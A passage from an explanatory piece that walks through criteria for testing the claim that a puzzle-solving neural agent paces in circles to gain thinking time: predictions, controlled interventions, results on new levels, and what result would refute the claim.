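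2. Did someone make a prediction before seeing the result, and do the rivals predict something else? Taufeeque and colleagues had a clear reason to expect the retrained agent to use the cheaper action. A confused agent would have used it too, so the success of that prediction says little about which explanation is right.
3. Is there an intervention with a control? Replacing circles with thinking steps is a good intervention. A useful control would be to disturb the network's memory at random by a similar amount, because any disturbance might be enough to break up a circle.
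4. Does it hold in new situations? In a smaller network, with one layer and one update per move, extra thinking removed about 60 percent of the early circles. On levels from other collections, many of them larger than the training levels, a few thinking steps usually helped, but one level needed 128, and the agent solved another with up to 16 steps and failed with 32 or more.
5. What would refute it? The computing-time explanation would be wrong if blocking the circles left the agent just as successful on the levels where they occur. Someone who can't name a result like this for their own explanation should treat it as a description of what the agent did.
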